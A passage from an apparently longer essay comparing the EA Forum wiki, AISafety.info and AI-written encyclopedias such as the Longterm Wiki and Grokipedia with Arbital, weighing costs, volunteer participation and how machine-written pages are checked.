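Grants of $17,000 and $34,200 supported Stafforini's work. Max Daniel, who wrote the rationale for the larger one in May 2021, listed Arbital among several similar projects that he thought "provide only limited value", even if some were ambiguous successes. But he thought that easy ways to contribute to the community were "in significant demand, and currently severely undersupplied". He expected that if the wiki went well, many students, researchers and professionals might edit it in their spare time.

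This was close to what Arbital's critics had predicted for an open site, and Daniel wrote it down before anyone knew the result. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) checked what happened. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication, though Sempere was initially sceptical of the wiki and said so.

The EA Wiki was open to newcomers. Its instructions told people with no wiki experience not to worry, and pointed them to a list of entries that needed work, each flagged with what to do. In April 2021 the forum held an "editing festival" to get people started. Sempere later counted the wiki edits of about 140 people connected with it.

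| Who | Wiki edits | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini, paid | 2,142 | 67% |
| Michael Aird | 734 | 23% |
| 34 other people | 299 | 9% |
| Just over 100 other people | 0 | 0% |

Daniel was one of the 34, with a single edit. Many of the people with no edits had presumably tagged forum posts, but these figures exclude tagging. Most of the editors were experienced forum users, so the wiki wasn't bringing in many newcomers. Sempere concluded that the festival had mostly failed to produce lasting work on the articles.

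By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them and imported 32,000 from an earlier reference site, EA Concepts. Volunteers had added 18,000, about 16%. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users to predict the volunteers' share at the start of 2023 in *By 2023, what fraction of total content* (2021), which resolved at 16.9%. So in the sixteen months after Sempere's figures, volunteers kept contributing in about the same proportion.

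Paying an editor did produce pages. The Effective Altruism Wiki grew 2.94 times as fast as LessWrong's wiki, about double what forecasters had expected, according to Metaculus' *By 2023, how fast will the Effective Altruism Wiki have grown* (2021). The pages were also fairly cheap, at 79 cents a word if both grants are divided by Stafforini's published words. He had more than 200,000 words in his notes, many of them unpublished. At 79 cents a word, Yudkowsky's 250,000 words on Arbital would have cost just under $200,000, less than the company raised from investors. That comparison makes Arbital's prospects look better than they were, since the forum's entries were mostly short summaries of other people's work.

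Readers were harder to attract. The wiki had about 68,600 page views in the year to October 2021, with an average visit of 77 seconds. That comes to roughly 1,470 hours of reading, although the two totals in the evaluation are 1,016 and 1,800. Stafforini spent between 1,040 and 1,800 hours over a year writing it, or about one hour for every hour of reading.

Sempere disliked this ratio because Stafforini was more experienced than most of the readers. The ratio is probably too harsh as a measure of value. An entry also listed forum posts on its subject, so someone who spent 20 seconds there and then ten minutes reading a good post had got what they came for. But this argument supports only the lists, which didn't need much writing.

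The evaluation also reports that Stafforini's working week had fallen from its usual 35 hours to about 20. Sempere thought the cause might be burnout from feeling that people didn't appreciate the wiki. One suggestion was to publish the longer articles as forum posts first, purely to improve his motivation. Money had got the pages written, but it hadn't made up for a lack of thanks and credit, as Yuan might have predicted.

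Aird may be an even better example. He made 734 edits and often sent articles to newcomers who could use them, so he knew who some of his readers were. Most volunteers on the wiki wrote without particular readers in mind. But Aird is only one enthusiastic editor, and he might have edited just as much without any newcomers to help.

#### After the grants

Stafforini did less work on the wiki while he was waiting for his grant to be renewed, but page views barely changed. This suggests that readers were mostly using existing content, at least over a few months.

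There is less evidence about the longer term. As of March 2026, *Wikis*, the EA Forum Wiki's entry on wiki projects, had not been edited since 16 April 2022, when Stafforini himself edited it. The entry is very short and may not have needed much editing, but it links to attempts at building wikis, and people had certainly made new attempts in those four years. An active group of volunteers would probably have added a link to one.

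The closed-doors explanation fits this case poorly. The forum had a steady supply of readers, gave friendly instructions and organised a festival, but few people kept editing. The best counterargument is that the wiki wasn't very visible. At least one long-time user noticed the link to it only after reading about the evaluation. But the festival participants knew about the wiki, and most of them never edited an article.

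The result also counts against the view that long, heavily linked pages put people off. Most entries on the forum's wiki were stubs, so a volunteer could improve one in a few minutes without reading seven earlier pages. If shared authorship were difficult only for long explanations, people should have liked this wiki much better. The result still fits the simpler claim that wikis of this kind depend on one or two committed people, whatever the length of the pages, as both the forum's wiki and Arbital's alignment pages seem to have done.

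The comparison with Arbital is imperfect because the forum's wiki competed with posts and comments on the same website, which were more rewarding to write. Sempere pointed out that a less experienced user who couldn't edit the wiki would probably write those instead, and that they might be just as useful. Arbital faced less of this competition in 2016, though people could easily write on Math StackExchange instead.

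### Short answers and paid writers

AISafety.info was closer to Arbital's subject. Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, started it as Stampy, an interactive FAQ about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Each question opens to show a short answer and related questions. Readers can also search for other questions and ask the editors to answer any that are missing.

This format removes much of what Yuan disliked about Arbital. Writers start from a question somebody might ask, and they usually don't have to fit the answer into a sequence. The team also tried to give contributors recognition. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* describes a reputation system called EigenKarma, in which contributors gave each other "stamps" for helpful feedback. The team considered those scores when choosing people for paid work.

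Volunteers built AISafety.info in their free time and had written some answers before the money arrived. The team then offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months to work on the answers full time. In 2023 the team announced another round with at least five places, along with a weekend "write-a-thon" open to others.

By October 2023, after two of these fellowships, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft, according to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The team thought the site was finally ready to show to LessWrong. Grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 had paid for the fellowships, according to AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. That comes to about $360 for each of the 280 answers. This is a rough figure because volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on the drafts, but it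 is close to the $300 that a page might have cost Arbital.

About 15,000 people also visited the site in the 30 days before the soft launch, although the team hadn't been trying very hard to attract them. Andreev's guess for Arbital's peak works out to between 1,500 and 6,000 visits a month, many of them by the same people.

This is good evidence that pay attracts writers, and it counts against the view that Arbital needed a complete design first. The writers worked in ordinary Google documents, and they wrote the answers even though the website was still awkward. One reader complained that opened questions piled up and that it was impossible to tell which one had led to which. Yudkowsky could reply that he was trying to attract volunteers, who might care more about the software than people paid a monthly fee.

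AISafety.info also supports part of the argument about shared authorship. Several people could write and edit short answers together, with Miles in charge of quality and a team leader, Steven Kaas, running the fellowships, but nobody there tried to write the sort of long course that Arbital wanted. In 2023 far more people knew something about AI risk than in 2016, and Miles already had a large audience, so a team with the same money in 2016 might have struggled to find five suitable writers.

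#### When the money ran short

AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal for $40,000, says "Stampy is about to die". The appeal had raised $395 as of May 2026. The project had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was down to what it called a skeleton crew, which had promised to finish a chatbot and a video with Miles. Writing more articles was last on its list of things to do with more funding.

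The site hadn't completely stopped publishing answers. Alignment Research Feed lists a new one from 26 February 2026 on representation theorems, which describe when someone with given preferences can be treated as maximising expected utility. This is the kind of fairly technical subject Arbital would have covered.

The forum's wiki and AISafety.info both came close to trying the seed payments that a commenter had proposed for Arbital in 2017. Both got good pages, but neither seems to have reached the stage where volunteers could take over. Volunteers' share of the forum's wiki stayed at about a sixth, and AISafety.info, after several years of open volunteering, still needed $6,000 a month for a minimal staff. Seed payments therefore look less promising than they did in 2017, though perhaps the two projects didn't pay for long enough. Sempere thought a wiki might need several years before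 anyone could call it a success or a failure.

### Machines as writers

All of these projects were designed for human writers. *Wikipedia, but written by AIs*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, instead proposes an encyclopedia in which AI systems write and edit every article, beginning with the thousand subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider most important. The post points out that volunteers would no longer be the bottleneck.

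Much of the proposal resembles Arbital. An article could have one version for a 12-year-old and another for adults, perhaps with separate ones for laymen and experts. One commenter imagined a tree of subjects, with general parent articles and more detailed children. *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents*, a similar proposal, also includes explanations at different levels of understanding. A machine can easily write the extra versions that were a burden for Arbital's few volunteers.

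Readers can also ask a chatbot instead of reading the encyclopedia, and that comes quite close to the personal tutor Andreev imagined in 2016. The LessWrong post's main reason for writing pages at all is that everyone sees the same text. A chatbot may tell each person what they want to hear, but other people can at least find a mistake on a public page.

The Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk and related subjects, shows how cheap the writing has become. It is a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the small organisation for which Sempere evaluated the forum's wiki. Language models write all of it, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A basic page costs about $3 to $6, and a better one $10 to $30. At $30 a page, 300 pages would cost $9,000, a tenth of what human writers would have charged Arbital at $30 an hour.

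The wiki has a low price, but it contains many percentages and letter grades, and any without a citation may be Claude's guess. Readers should also expect some inconsistent terminology, which is the same problem as Maria's odds. A machine could in principle reread every page after each change, which no volunteer would do, but evidently that doesn't yet happen automatically.

#### Who checks the pages

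The best-known encyclopedia of this kind is Grokipedia, which uses Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. Musk announced the site about two months after the LessWrong proposal. A writer for Prospect looked up their own entry and found that Grok had generated a false subtitle for their first book. They registered and suggested a correction with a citation, but only Grok could check the suggestion and change the text. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, also criticises the site for its closed approach and for lacking many of Wikipedia's interactive features.

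One wrong subtitle isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and newer models may make fewer mistakes like this. The case is useful because the book's author found the error. An author can check their own book's subtitle in seconds, while most other readers would never have noticed the mistake. An encyclopedia that can't easily use such corrections wastes expert help that takes little effort to give. The LessWrong post suggested something similar to Grokipedia's system, with human comments that the AIs could accept or reject, but left open whether trusted people should check the comments first.

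Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline on 24 November 2025 that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline is a year old, and its remark that models aren't good at creating entirely new articles may be out of date. But Wikipedia has another reason to be careful, because its volunteers would have to check the articles, and models can write them much faster than volunteers can read them.

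A commenter on the LessWrong proposal mentioned a case where this has already happened on a large scale. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, had generated an article for each of 15,616 human genes. At half an hour per article, a biologist would need about 7,800 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to check them all. The commenter couldn't tell which version of the articles was online or whether the improved ones had been published, so finding out which version to check might also take some effort.

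For a smaller reference work, the shortage is less severe, though it doesn't disappear. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to write a good explanation but only two to check one. The expert could then approve five pages in the time it takes to write one. At $100 an hour, checking 300 pages would cost $60,000, which is far more than the machine's writing would cost but a fifth of what experts would charge to write the pages.

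That estimate depends entirely on the two-hour figure. Two hours is plausible for a page on Bayes' rule, where a mathematician can work through the example and check whether the answer is 43%, but less plausible for a page on alignment. An expert could confirm that a machine-written version of "Nearest unblocked strategy" was clear and had no false citations, and still need days to decide whether Christiano's objection to it was right.

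The LessWrong post suggests that several AIs could check each other's changes by voting on them, with a separate place for the AIs that disagree. *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* would give the most authority to the models that had proved most reliable. This should catch slips and the bias of a single company's model, but it works less well for errors that the models share. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of an old myth about a hanged munchkin in *The Wizard of Oz*, which people have repeated so often that a model might treat it as important. In alignment, models trained on the same common misunderstandings of a term such as "pivotal act" could easily agree on the wrong definition.

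AISafety.info planned to combine the two kinds of writing. People would answer common questions, and a chatbot would search the research literature for the rest and cite its sources. But the chatbot also needed maintenance. A reader commenting on *AI Safety Chatbot*, AISafety.info's announcement of the prototype, noticed that the chatbot's collection of papers hadn't been updated. The later fundraising appeal lists making a better chatbot "that MIRI is happy with" among the team's remaining tasks, which requires expert checking.

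The Longterm Wiki also depends on people in another way. A new page still costs only a few dollars, but someone has to decide which pages the wiki needs and read the results. In June 2026 QURI announced that its founder, Ozzie Gooen, who had done most of the work for the previous year, was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and that it would have no full-time employees. QURI listed three pieces of software it will keep running and two it will close, but the Longterm Wiki is in neither group.
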